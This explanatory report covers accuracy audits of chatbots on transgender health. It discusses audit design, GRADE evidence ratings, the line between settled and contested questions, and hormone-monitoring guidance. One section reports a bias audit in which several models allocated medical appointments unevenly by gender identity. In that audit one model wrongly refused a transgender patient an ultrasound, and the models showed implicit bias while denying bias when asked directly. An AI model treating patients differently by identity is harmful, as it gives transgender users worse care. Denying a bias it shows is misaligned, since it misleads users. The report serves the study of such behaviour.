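# Settled and contested questions in accuracy audits of chatbots on transgender health

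## How chatbot accuracy audits work and what care they ask about

In an accuracy audit, researchers or journalists ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and score its answers against a standard. Some audits cover transgender health, and two ordinary questions illustrate a difficulty in scoring the answers. One user types, "I started testosterone four months ago, which blood tests do I need?" Another types, "My child is 13 and wants puberty blockers. Should we say yes?"

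A marker can look up the answer to the question about blood tests. Clinicians who disagree about much else in this field would all check the testosterone level and the haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, which testosterone can raise too far. A correct answer here is one that matches what informed clinicians agree on, so a chatbot that leaves out the haematocrit has made a mistake. The question about the 13-year-old has no agreed answer. Experts who have read the same studies disagree about how much blockers help, and two families who accepted every fact could still choose differently. A marker can catch a false statement in the reply, such as a wrong account of what the drug does, but a "correct" recommendation can only mean one that agrees with whichever authority the auditor picked. Below, "settled" refers to questions like the one on blood tests, and "contested"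 to questions like the one on blockers.

### The six steps of an audit

An auditor chooses the questions, prompts the model, sets an answer key, chooses raters, scores the answers and combines the scores. Choices at each step can change the final score. The method is much the same across medicine, so audits of other conditions also show how it works.

For an audit on men's reproductive health, Caglar, Yildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Chat Generative Pretrained Transformer (ChatGPT)*, collected common questions from health forums, hospital websites, YouTube and Instagram, and added recommendations from the European Association of Urology's guideline. A question based on a guideline recommendation already has an answer, while a forum question may have no agreed answer but may be closer to what people want to know. Each question, together with the answer or criteria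 for scoring it, is called an item. Audits tend to have few items, often between a dozen and several dozen.

The auditor then has to decide what to type, into which model, and how many times. A question can be open ("what are the risks of...?") or closed ("is it true that...?"). The auditor can also give the chatbot instructions beforehand. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, an audit that used real queries from the Melbourne Sexual Health Centre, describes a text prompt that the clinic wrote from publicly available information. Readers don't learn much from an audit of a specially prompted chatbot about the standard version that most people use at home.

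The date of an audit also matters. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, researchers put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and again, with a newer model, in 2026. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57. Four answers became fully accurate and none lost that rating, but chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about one time in eight, so the improvement is not statistically significant. Still, the two scores describe different products, and a score without a model name and a date is hard to use.

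The answer key is the guideline, evidence review or expert judgement that raters mark replies against. On the blood-test question the choice of key hardly matters, since the major guidelines agree. On the blocker question it can decide the mark, because a reply that recommends blockers for a carefully assessed adolescent may pass under a guideline that supports them and fail under a review that finds the evidence too weak. Sometimes no guideline exists. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, Abdessater, Touma Sawaya and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT sixteen questions, drawn from patients' own queries, about a rare condition with no standard guidelines for diagnosis or treatment. In such cases, a rating of "accurate" may mean little more than that the specialists who marked the reply agreed.

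Auditors must next choose who those specialists are. Caglar and colleagues used three urologists. *Evaluating the Potential of Large Language Models for Vestibular Rehabilitation Education*, an audit on the treatment of balance disorders, also used three experts, who marked independently, and took the median as the final rating. The median sensibly stops one eccentric rater from distorting the result, but it also hides a lone dissent. If two raters call an answer comprehensive and the third calls it completely wrong, the final rating is "comprehensive". Losing the dissent is probably harmless on a settled question, but on a contested one the dissent may be the most informative thing in the data. A panel of three people who all work in the same kind of clinic may never produce it.

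Audits also use different scoring scales. The balance-disorder audit had four grades, and experts rated nine of ChatGPT's 20 answers comprehensive, five correct but inadequate, one mixed and five completely wrong. The pass rate is 45% if only comprehensive answers count, and 70% if correct but inadequate answers count too.

The last step is to combine the scores for all the items into one percentage or average, and most readers see only this pooled score. In *Assessing ChatGPT's Capability in Addressing Thyroid Cancer Patient Queries*, reviewers agreed that the answers were accurate in 57% of their ratings, but the ratings differed significantly between categories of question and were lowest for questions about treatment. A larger audit in the journal *BMJ Open* covered five chatbots and five areas of health. It reached the public through headlines such as The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots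 give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*, but the chatbots did better on vaccines and cancer than on stem cells and nutrition, and better on closed questions than on open ones. A pooled score doesn't show such differences, so the auditor has to report them separately if readers are to see them. If an audit includes both settled and contested items, the pooled score also combines plain mistakes with disagreements between experts.

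### Accuracy audits and bias audits

Accuracy audits are easy to confuse with bias audits, which compare how a model treats people of different identities. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, ran a bias audit on seven models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, in English and Spanish. One part was a word-association test. The researchers gave each model positive and negative words in eight categories, among them appearance, risk and truthfulness, and asked it to attach every word to either "transgender" or "cisgender" (the term for people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth). They scored each category like this:

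bias = N_t / (N_t + P_t) + P_c / (N_c + P_c) − 1

N and P are the numbers of negative and positive words, and t and c stand for "transgender" and "cisgender". Suppose a model gets five negative and five positive words, and assigns four of the negative words and one positive word to "transgender" and the rest to "cisgender". Its score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 would mean no lean either way, and 1 would mean that the model assigned every negative word to "transgender" and every positive word to "cisgender". Most scores were above 0 in both languages, even though the same models showed no bias when the researchers asked them about it directly.

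In the other part, the models had to give a single medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender. Hirsch and colleagues used 100 pairs and showed each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. The OpenAI and Google models gave the transgender patient more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health. Most models gave the cisgender patient more of the appointments for gynaecology and breast care. When the researchers added symptoms of equal urgency to both profiles, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

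None of this needs an answer key, because the patients in each pair have equal needs and the test is whether the model's choices depend on identity. A model could list every blood test for testosterone treatment and still allocate appointments unevenly, or treat everybody alike and be wrong about the blood tests. Unequal treatment and medical error sometimes overlap. Meta's Llama 3 70B turned down a transgender patient for a transvaginal ultrasound on the grounds that transition treatment had removed the need for one, a medical error that an accuracy audit could also have caught.

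### The treatments, the guidelines and the words for them

Puberty blockers stop the pituitary gland from sending the signals that make the ovaries or testes produce sex hormones, which pauses puberty while the patient takes them. Doctors also prescribe them to children whose puberty starts far too early. In transgender care, blockers are a treatment for adolescents, and *Gender-Dysphoric/Gender-Incongruent Persons*, a summary of the Endocrine Society's guideline for family doctors, advises against any hormone treatment before puberty. Endocrine News' *Endocrine Experts Unite to Call for Evidence-based Policies* describes blockers as "completely reversible". People who argue for access to the treatment use that wording, and other experts dispute it.

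Transgender men and some non-binary people take testosterone, usually as an injection or a gel. It deepens the voice, brings facial and body hair and in most cases stops periods. The voice stays low even if the person later stops taking it. Transgender women take oestrogen as tablets, patches or injections, often with a second drug that lowers testosterone or blocks its effects. Oestrogen makes breasts grow, softens the skin and moves body fat towards the hips, but it does not raise a voice that has already deepened at puberty.

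The main operations are on the chest, face and genitals. Chest surgery removes breast tissue (mastectomy) or adds implants. Facial surgery reshapes bone and soft tissue to make the face look more feminine or more masculine. Genital surgery includes vaginoplasty, which builds a vagina, commonly from the skin of the penis; phalloplasty, which builds a penis from a flap of skin taken from elsewhere on the body, often the forearm; and metoidioplasty, which makes a smaller penis from a clitoris that testosterone has enlarged.

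Auditors who grade chatbot answers against a written reference mostly use two documents. One is the Standards of Care, version 8 (SOC-8), published in 2022 by the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), an association of clinicians and researchers in the field. WPATH published its first standards in 1979, when it had a different name. The current version has more than a hundred authors and covers the full range of care, from assessment and mental health to surgery and cancer screening.

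The other, narrower guideline comes from the Endocrine Society, a professional body of hormone specialists. Hembree and Cohen-Kettenis (2017) wrote the guideline, *Endocrine treatment of gender-dysphoric/gender-incongruent persons*, with a Society-appointed task force of nine experts, a methodologist and a medical writer. They used GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of an estimated effect from high to very low. The Society invites its more than 18,000 members to comment on drafts. It has said that it is updating the 2017 text, so an audit that uses that text as its answer key may need to be rescored.

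The name of this care is disputed. Many clinicians say "gender-affirming care", and a one-page explainer from the Endocrine Society uses that term to include a young child's new hairstyle and clothes. The Trevor Project's *Breaking Down the Data*, from a US charity for LGBTQ+ young people, uses "transgender healthcare" for treatments that bring a person's body into line with their gender. The US government called the same treatments "sex-rejecting procedures" in a proposed rule against publicly funding them for minors, which the Endocrine Society (2026) opposed in a letter that February. The government's and clinicians' phrases both imply a judgement about the treatments. This report uses "transition care" from here on to mean puberty blockers, hormones and surgery that change sex characteristics, excluding haircuts and talking therapy. Auditors also have to choose a term for their questions,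 and that choice could plausibly influence some of the answers.

### Who asks chatbots these questions

Many Americans now ask chatbots about health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason, including 44% of those aged 18 to 29. Of all adults, 20% used them to understand lab results and 18% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. Both reasons fit transgender health fairly well. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reported a lower figure, a quarter of adults, from a Gallup survey in late 2025.

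Many of these users do not follow up with a professional. In an early 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health saw a mental health professional. Among users under 30, 38% said that lacking a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason they turned to AI.

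Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 by Thorn, a child-safety charity. Two thirds had used a chatbot or an AI companion, and Vilcarino reports that 26% had sought information or advice about puberty or sexual health. Those topics cover much more than puberty blockers, so the figure is weak evidence of how many children ask about blockers.

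There is less data on transgender adults. In *Exploring the role of ChatGPT in decision making for gender-affirming surgery*, Koss, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 207 US adults in January 2024, recruited through Prolific, an online panel that pays its members, rather than through a clinic. Most (89%) were interested in surgery and 73% had used ChatGPT, but only 6.7% had used it to learn about surgery. Online forums and medical websites were far more common sources. Of those who had asked ChatGPT about surgery, 80% had moderate to high trust in its answers and 40% felt it had influenced their decision for the better. But this group was only about 14 people, so one different answer would change either percentage by about seven points.

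The survey is also old by the standards of this technology. The share of US adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to a second poll by KFF (2026). Transgender people's use has probably grown too, though perhaps not as fast. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 21 of them transgender, about 15 situations in which someone might want advice on health or relationships. Transgender respondents were on average about 5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, though with so few people the plausible range runs from 12 points less likely to 2.5 points more likely. Some LGBTQ+ respondents avoided chatbots because they worried about privacy or flattery, while others expected chatbots to be less biased than the people around them.

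## What makes a medical question settled or contested

A question is settled if informed clinicians answer it the same way whichever major guideline they follow, and new evidence is unlikely to reverse that answer. Agreement alone is not enough, because it can rest on studies that a better one could overturn. In the 1990s, many doctors prescribed hormones after menopause partly to protect the heart, and the question looked settled until a large American trial in 2002 found that a common combination gave no such protection.

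A question is evidence-contested when informed experts disagree because the studies are weak, few or conflicting. It is value-contested when people would disagree even if they agreed on every fact. Many questions have both settled and contested parts, which a marker has to score separately. For example, answering "What do puberty blockers do, and should my daughter take them?" involves some undisputed pharmacology and a disputed decision.

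### Four tests

An auditor can start by looking the item up in the major guidelines. If they agree, the item may be settled, though agreement means more when their authors worked independently. WPATH co-sponsored the Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline, so that guideline's agreement with WPATH's own SOC-8 counts for less. A guideline or evidence review by people outside both groups is a better check.

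The auditor also needs to know how certain the evidence is, usually from a GRADE rating. Further research is unlikely to reverse a conclusion when certainty is high. A reversal is more plausible when certainty is low, but a low rating doesn't prove that anybody disagrees with the conclusion.

An auditor can see disagreement in a varied panel's ratings by looking at the spread as well as the average. Suppose nine clinicians rate from 1 to 9 how far they agree that a reply should recommend some treatment. If all nine choose 5, the average is 5. If they choose 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the average and the median are still 5. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0 in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

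The remaining test is whether people would still disagree if they agreed on all the facts. An auditor can run it by asking raters to suppose, for example, that a trial showed a treatment relieves severe distress in nine patients out of ten and leaves one in ten infertile, and then to rate the item again. If the ratings now converge, the dispute was about evidence; otherwise, it was at least partly about values. *Teaching about Terrorism* (2023), a text for citizenship teachers, likewise says that people can build opposing arguments about controversial issues from the same facts.

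Disputes about values also come in several forms. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) summarises a scheme by the philosopher of education Robert Dearden, which ranks controversies by how hard they are to resolve. The easiest lack only evidence. In harder ones, people weigh the same considerations differently or disagree about which considerations count at all. In the hardest, they bring different worldviews to the whole issue. For example, two parents may both care about distress now and fertility later but weigh them differently. Their disagreement is deeper if one thinks a 13-year-old's own wish is a reason in itself and the other thinks only the likely outcome matters.

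Some disputes are about what a word means. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, by Sowey and Lockrobin, describes a history class that discussed when emancipated American slaves became free. No document could settle the question until the pupils agreed on what freedom meant. "Are puberty blockers reversible?" has the same problem. One clinician may take "reversible" to mean that puberty resumes when the patient stops the drug, and another that the patient ends up exactly as they would have been without it. The two could agree on every finding and still give opposite answers. An auditor can often fix an item like this by rewriting it.

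### How GRADE rates evidence

Reviewers who use GRADE first define the question. *Core GRADE 1*, the first paper in a series on the essentials of the system, divides a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome. A treatment can have moderate-certainty evidence for one effect and very low-certainty evidence for another, so "the evidence for hormones is low certainty" means little without the population and the outcome.

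According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, evidence from randomised trials then starts at a high level and evidence from observational studies at a low one. The menopause case shows why, because women who chose hormones already tended to be healthier and better off, which made the hormones look protective. In a randomised trial the drug is assigned by chance, so such differences tend to even out.

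Reviewers then look for five problems that can lower the rating, normally by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one:

- risk of bias, such as heavy dropout or patients who knew which treatment they were getting;
- imprecision, when there are so few patients that the plausible range runs from real benefit to none;
- inconsistency, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why;
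- indirectness, when the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question;
- publication bias, when researchers or companies have probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

Suppose two randomised trials find that a drug relieves anxiety. Their evidence starts with a rating of high. Reviewers lower it one level for imprecision, because the trials had only 60 patients between them, and another for indirectness, because all 60 were adults and the question is about 14-year-olds. That leaves the rating at low. An observational study with heavy dropout would start at low and finish at very low. Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly when rigorous observational studies find a very large effect, or one that grows with the dose.

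A low certainty rating means that the true effect may be substantially smaller or larger than the estimate. Reviewers can also have high-certainty evidence that a treatment fails, which is a different finding. A chatbot makes a mistake if it reports "low certainty" as "doesn't work", "no evidence" or "proven".

A guideline panel judges the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence. It makes a strong recommendation when it thinks the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens, or the reverse. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a strong recommendation implies nearly all fully informed people would choose the same option, while a weak one implies that most would but a minority would not, typically because they have different values. A weak recommendation can therefore be based on excellent evidence. If trials show beyond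 doubt that a drug brings a modest benefit and an unpleasant side effect, the facts are settled, but whether to take the drug still depends on how a patient weighs the two.

The opposite combination, a strong recommendation on weak evidence, should be rare, because a panel unsure of the benefits and harms can seldom be confident about the balance between them. But it is accepted when a patient will probably die without treatment and a drug might help. A panel may also strongly advise against a drug that might cause catastrophic harm. *ENGINE*, a guide to guideline-writing for hernia surgeons, says that low-certainty evidence cannot produce a strong recommendation by itself, but lets the panel raise or lower the strength on other grounds.

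Guidelines often make strong recommendations based on low certainty evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* covers 202 recommendations in eight national guidelines. Almost three quarters were strong, and 64% of the strong ones rested on low or very low certainty evidence. Most of these matched one of five situations that GRADE's developers accept as justification, but none of the guidelines explained this to readers. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* judged such recommendations appropriate in 91 of 104 cases in guidelines that used GRADE, but in only 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine. An auditor can't assume an item is settled because a recommendation is labelled "strong", and should look for the panel's reasons.

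An auditor also cannot infer from "low certainty" that an item is contested. Few researchers would run a trial that withheld haematocrit checks from half the patients on testosterone, so trial evidence for the checks will probably remain limited. But the test is cheap and guards against a known risk, and it is hard to imagine a study that would make clinicians stop ordering it.

### What "contested" does not mean

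A difficult question can still be settled. Most doctors might struggle to work out how a patient's epilepsy drug interacts with her oestrogen, yet the pharmacists who know the subject may all give the same answer. If a chatbot gets this wrong, the auditor should count it like any other error, even though the question was hard.

Public controversy is also a poor guide to whether a medical question is settled. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose argument U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, distinguishes disputes between experts and much of the public from disputes among experts alone. The public argues about whether vaccines cause autism, for example, but researchers have looked repeatedly and found no link. Endocrinologists, on the other hand, disagree about which drug to pair with oestrogen, a dispute that hardly anyone outside the field has heard of. Some questions in transgender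 health are settled even though the subject is heated. People disagree about who should take testosterone, but it is not a reliable contraceptive for anyone who does.

A treatment's legal status doesn't determine whether the medical questions about it are settled, though the two are easy to confuse. A law against prescribing blockers to minors does not change what the drug does to bone, and a legislature can ban a well-supported treatment or permit a useless one. Laws do create some settled questions, since "can a doctor in Texas prescribe blockers to a 14-year-old as transition care?" has a correct answer on any given date. An auditor should keep that question separate from whether the doctor ought to prescribe them.

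A question that nobody can answer yet may still be a settled item. For example, a chatbot might be asked how common hip fractures are at 70 among people who took puberty blockers for gender dysphoria as teenagers. Doctors began to use the drugs for this purpose in the late 1980s, so nobody in that group has reached 70. The correct reply is that no one knows, and experts should agree on that even if they disagree on other questions. A chatbot that offers a percentage is wrong. Experts may well dispute how worried to be in the meantime, but that is a separate item.

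### When a question should count as open

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about how teachers should decide which questions to present as open and which to teach with an answer. On the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if a number of people dispute it. Dearden rejected this in a 1981 article, pointing out that children argue about capital cities when an atlas would end the argument, and that if a counter-assertion were enough, even the shape of the Earth would become controversial. Under his alternative, now called the epistemic criterion, an issue is controversial when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason".

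Michael Hand defended the criterion in 2008. He argued that the central aim of education is rational thought, and that a teacher who stays neutral when the evidence is decisive gives pupils the impression that evidence doesn't settle anything. In earlier work, he had argued that a teacher who gets pupils to believe something beyond the evidence must have used something other than reasons. Hand also applies the criterion to moral questions. In the Tes article *Some topics are not open to debate*, he complains that classroom materials treat bullying as a matter with two sides. This matters to auditors because a question about values is not automatically value-contested. It is settled, for example, that a receptionist may not tell a patient's employer that the patient is transgender without the patient's consent.

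Warnick and Smith doubt the argument about neutrality, because pupils whose teacher leaves them alone with a maths problem do not conclude that it has no answer. Warnick and Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher endorses a position, gives the reasons and invites pupils to say why it might be wrong. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts their objection and adds another, that reasons can make a belief rational without making its denial irrational. A teacher can therefore persuade people of a disputable view honestly.

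Tillson nevertheless keeps the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where a false belief is harmful, such as the proposition that smoking causes cancer. Most items in a health audit are momentous, so his narrower version still covers them. He also worries about soft-directive teaching, because a teacher who uses one tone for everything may present the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs with the same confidence as the fact that dinosaurs existed. A chatbot with the same fault would either present the asteroid theory as certain or treat the existence of dinosaurs as open to debate.

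Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, defends a later version of the criterion that avoids a sharp line between open and closed questions. He argues that schools should promote confidence in proportion to the evidence, which suits a scale with four levels of certainty better than a yes-or-no rule does. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens, whom he answers, hold that public policy and its justification must be acceptable to all politically reasonable people. Their objection has more force against a ministry that sets a curriculum than against a researcher who scores a chatbot, though a regulator who required chatbots to pass an audit would have to answer it. Hand has largely kept his position. In *Revisited* (2025), he surveys the objections to his 2008 article and argues that one of them, which he calls the value worry, fails.

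Anders and Shudak offer a rival test, under which an issue is controversial if experts in the relevant fields disagree about it and it matters in the pupils' lives. They point out that Copernican astronomy and plate tectonics both began as minority views that contradicted what everyone supposedly knew. The test has a practical advantage for auditors, who can count expert opinions more easily than they can measure reasonableness. But it only shifts the difficulty to deciding who is an expert.

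### A manufactured controversy and an enforced consensus

In *Manufactured scientific controversy*, Leah Ceccarelli, who studies the rhetoric of science, examined AIDS dissent, global warming scepticism and intelligent design. In each case, advocates claimed that scientists were still debating a question on which they overwhelmingly agreed, and used norms of balance to get their views heard. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (2010) distinguishes such campaigns that aim to delay a policy from those that promote a new one, such as the demand that schools teach intelligent design alongside evolution.

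The behavioural criterion fails badly on the question of whether HIV causes AIDS. People really did dispute this, so an auditor who followed the criterion would have called the question contested and given a chatbot full marks for presenting two sides. The epistemic criterion gives the right result because the evidence refuted the denial. To apply it, an auditor has to examine that evidence, since the style of an argument doesn't show whether it is sound. Ceccarelli observes, in a passage quoted in The Skeptic's Dictionary, that people who manufacture controversies appeal to free speech and to new ideas against a "repressive orthodoxy". Honest dissenters make the same appeals. Her earlier definition of a manufactured controversy, which *Understanding Manufactroversies* reproduces, also required a motive of profit or extreme ideology and an intent to confuse. Auditors can leave out that part,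 because they can check a claim against the studies much more reliably than they can judge motives and intent.

An enforced consensus has the opposite effect. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that experts could not tell gay men from straight men by their psychological test results. But a gay psychiatrist who objected openly risked his career, and John Fryer wore a mask when he addressed the association's 1972 meeting. For much of that period, an auditor who relied on visible disagreement among psychiatrists would have found little and classed the question as settled. The expert-disagreement test would have had the same defect. The epistemic criterion does better, because the evidence for a disorder was poor however many people endorsed it, though it still depends on someone being willing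 to point that out.

Tillson explains why such agreement is weaker evidence. If he works out a complicated sum and another person gets the same result, he has more reason to trust it only if that person worked independently and didn't copy his answer. He adds that strict independence is too much to ask, because climate scientists agree largely through collaboration. An auditor can instead ask whether a member of the profession could have reached the other conclusion and published it without serious consequences. Anonymous ratings help because they let people report a view that they would not defend at a conference.

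The charge of enforced consensus is also easy to make and hard to verify. Reich (2025) makes it about reading lessons in *How Ideology, Not Science, Determined Teaching Children to Read in Ontario*, and the educators he criticises would presumably dispute his account. Both charges appear in the debate over transition care for minors, where some supporters say that opponents manufactured the doubts and some critics say that professional bodies enforced the agreement. Neither charge is a substitute for examining the studies, and each could be true of only some claims.

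### Who decides which items are contested

Each of these tests depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. Sowey and Lockrobin, who lead philosophy discussions in schools, raise this objection to Hand's scheme, which relies on teachers to sort controversial questions from uncontroversial ones. They expect teachers to get it wrong often, because people read evidence in ways that suit their existing beliefs and those of their friends. Intelligence doesn't prevent this, and research that Sowey and Lockrobin cite suggests that sophisticated thinkers may be worse at noticing their own bias. Teachers also mostly work alone, with no colleague to object. A panel of three specialists from the same field is only slightly better protected against these mistakes.

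Separating settled questions from contested ones does not protect an audit from bias if the people classifying them all belong to one side, because they will tend to classify their own opinion as settled fact. In a hypothetical audit of 40 items, 30 are settled and 10 are about whether minors should have blockers. The chatbot gets 27 of the 30 right and advises caution on the other 10. Classifiers who all prescribe blockers might call all 40 items settled and mark the cautious replies wrong, for a score of 27 out of 40, or 68%. Classifiers who all oppose the treatment might also call everything settled but mark the same replies right, for 37 out of 40, or 93%. In both cases, the chatbot got 3 of the 30 settled items wrong.

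One remedy is to call an item settled only when people from each side agree that it is. This protects against a one-sided panel, but it also gives every faction a veto, so a few determined dissenters could turn HIV into a contested item. A dissenter should therefore have to give a reason that others can examine. Anders and Shudak doubt that any expert is free of perspective, and propose asking instead whether the reasoning is ad hoc, meaning that it uses assumptions made only to reach the desired conclusion. A rater would fail that test by dismissing observational studies when they favour blockers and relying on them when they suggest harm, or by doing the reverse.

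The kinds of experts who take part also matter. Clinicians who prescribe these treatments know the patients but have a professional stake in the answer, while specialists in evidence review know how studies can mislead but may never have met a patient with gender dysphoria. A panel of only clinicians would probably classify some items differently from a panel of only evidence reviewers, and an auditor who recruits both will at least find out which items those are.

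## Questions with clear answers: hormone monitoring, drug interactions and surgical aftercare

Informed clinicians give the same answers to many questions from adults who already take hormones or have had surgery. These questions cover the blood tests needed during hormone treatment, the medicines that interact with hormones, and recovery from surgery. In each area, clinicians tend to agree on the general answer but not on some exact numbers or timetables, so one question can be settled while a closely related one is not.

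### Guidelines that agree, and guidelines that copy

In July 2026, the Endocrine Society's website still presented the 2017 text by Hembree and Cohen-Kettenis as its guideline. In CNN's *Major medical society re-examines clinical guidelines for gender-affirming care* (2024), Joshua Safer, who helped write the 2017 version and chairs the committee revising it, expected the work to take about three years, which points to early 2027.

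WPATH's standards are not an independent check on the Endocrine Society's guideline, because WPATH co-sponsored it. *Care of Transgender Patients* (Boyd, Hackett and Bewley, 2022) compares the advice of different bodies. The version of WPATH's standards it covers gave no specific doses and referred doctors to the Endocrine Society's guideline for hormone regimens and laboratory monitoring. A newer study, *One-year changes in body composition and phase angle*, attributes the same hormone targets to both organisations.

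Two other groups provide better checks. Thomas, Winston-McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *ADLM Guidance Document on Incorporating Gender Diversity in Pathology and Laboratory Medicine*, reviewed the evidence test by test for an American association of laboratory specialists and rejected some of the Endocrine Society's advice. Silver, Calvey and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best-Practice Healthcare for Transgender Patients*, compared international guidelines with those of British gender clinics. They criticise how these guidelines were developed, citing the Cass Review, an independent review of England's gender services for young people, which found that the major guidelines create an illusion of consensus by citing each other. Neither group started from scratch, but their agreement with a recommendation means more because both are willing to disagree.

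### Blood tests during hormone treatment

The Endocrine Society's guideline (Hembree, 2017) includes a schedule for the two tests in the opening example, testosterone and haematocrit. Clinicians measure haematocrit before treatment, every three months in the first year, and once or twice a year after that. They measure testosterone every three months until it reaches the normal male range, typically 320 to 1,000 ng/dL, and also monitor weight, blood pressure and blood fats. So someone four months into treatment should have had a baseline haematocrit test and one follow-up.

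Testosterone increases output of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red-cell production, and makes more iron available for the new cells. Thomas and colleagues report that red-cell measures match those of other men by six months. In some people they keep rising. Too many red cells thicken the blood, which can contribute to clots and strokes, and the patient may have no symptoms beforehand. If a chatbot omits the haematocrit test, the rise could go undetected when a lower dose might have corrected it. A chatbot that quotes the female range can also cause a false alarm, because a healthy result for someone on testosterone may look too high.

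The Society rates its recommendation for regular monitoring as weak and the evidence as low certainty, but Silver and colleagues found wide agreement on checking testosterone and the blood count.

For a transgender woman on oestrogen, the core tests measure testosterone and oestradiol, the main natural form of oestrogen. The Endocrine Society and WPATH both advise testing every three months in the first year and once or twice a year afterwards. Thomas and colleagues add that this schedule fits how quickly the results change. Very high doses of oestrogen can raise the risk of blood clots without making the treatment work better.

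Some people who can't get a prescription may ask whether they can take contraceptive pills instead. The answer is no, because most combined pills contain ethinyloestradiol, a synthetic oestrogen that is harder to monitor and may carry a high risk of clots. Hembree describes a 20-fold increase in clots in a Dutch group of transgender patients, which may have been due to this drug. The rate fell when clinicians stopped prescribing it. The usual oestradiol test also can't be used to monitor ethinyloestradiol, so a patient could take far too much and get a reassuring result.

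Many transgender women in the US also take spironolactone, which blocks testosterone's effects. It is also a diuretic that makes the kidneys retain potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat. The guideline calls for a potassium test every three months in the first year and once a year after that. According to *Review of adult gender transition medications*, high potassium is uncommon and passes quickly in most transgender women. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether a healthy 25-year-old needs four tests in her first year, but they would all agree that potassium is what to monitor.

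A correct list of tests is not much use if the patient has them at the wrong time. Hembree recommends taking a sample midway between doses for the common testosterone injections, enanthate and cypionate. For the long-acting undecanoate, the right time is just before the next dose. People who use gel should wait until they have applied it daily for at least a week, and then have the test at least two hours after an application. Thomas and colleagues warn that gel on the skin where the needle goes in can contaminate the sample and give a falsely high reading, which may lead a patient to cut a dose that was correct.

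"I'm on testosterone and my periods have stopped. Do I still need contraception?" The answer is yes if the patient has a uterus and ovaries, has sex that could lead to pregnancy and doesn't want to become pregnant. Ovulation can still happen on testosterone, but this is easy to miss because the drug lowers fertility and usually stops periods. Testosterone can harm a developing fetus, and somebody who no longer expects a period may not notice a pregnancy for months. Epocrates' *ASRM issues practical guidance for gender-diverse reproductive care* (2026) summarises new advice from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine that doctors should base contraception on anatomy, treatment history and the patient's goals rather than on gender identity alone.

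### Where the agreement on monitoring stops

Clinicians agree much more about what to measure than about what counts as a good result. The table compares the 2017 guideline with the two later reviews.

| | Hembree | Thomas and colleagues | Guidance compared by Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe haematocrit on testosterone | Above 50% listed as very high risk | Use the male reference range | Limits from 48% to 54% |
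| Oestradiol target | 100–200 pg/mL (367–734 pmol/L) | Data support a wider range | 200–600, 400–600 or 250–1,000 pmol/L, among others |
| Testosterone target on oestrogen | Below 50 ng/dL (1.7 nmol/L) | A higher level may be enough on spironolactone | From below 1.7 to below 3 nmol/L |
| Prolactin on oestrogen | At least yearly during transition, then every two years | Only if there are symptoms | Several clinics test it |
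| Liver tests | Not on the standard monitoring lists | No routine long-term testing | Many clinics test them |

Clinics set different haematocrit limits, so a reading of 51% is too high at one and acceptable at another. Guidelines also differ on oestradiol. A level of 250 pmol/L is below the Endocrine Society's target but within a British range of 200 to 600, while 700 is within the Society's target but above the British range. Thomas and colleagues say that the Society's target rests on expert opinion. Researchers at Mount Sinai found that only about a third of patients whose testosterone was on target also met the oestradiol guideline, and suggest that testosterone may be the more dependable guide to treatment. An auditor can safely ask which hormones a transgender woman should have tested. If a question asks for the ideal oestradiol level, a fair marking scheme would accept any range from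 a recognised guideline and give full marks to an answer stating that the ranges differ.

Experts disagree about whether people taking oestrogen need regular prolactin tests. Oestrogen stimulates the pituitary cells that make prolactin, and doctors worried that years of treatment might cause a tumour there. The 2017 guideline suggests regular testing, although it describes the risk as probably very low. Thomas and colleagues think the more likely cause is cyproterone, a testosterone-lowering drug common in Europe but not approved in the US, and they reject routine testing. A chatbot that doesn't mention prolactin would therefore lose a mark if the answer key followed the guideline, but not if it followed Thomas and colleagues.

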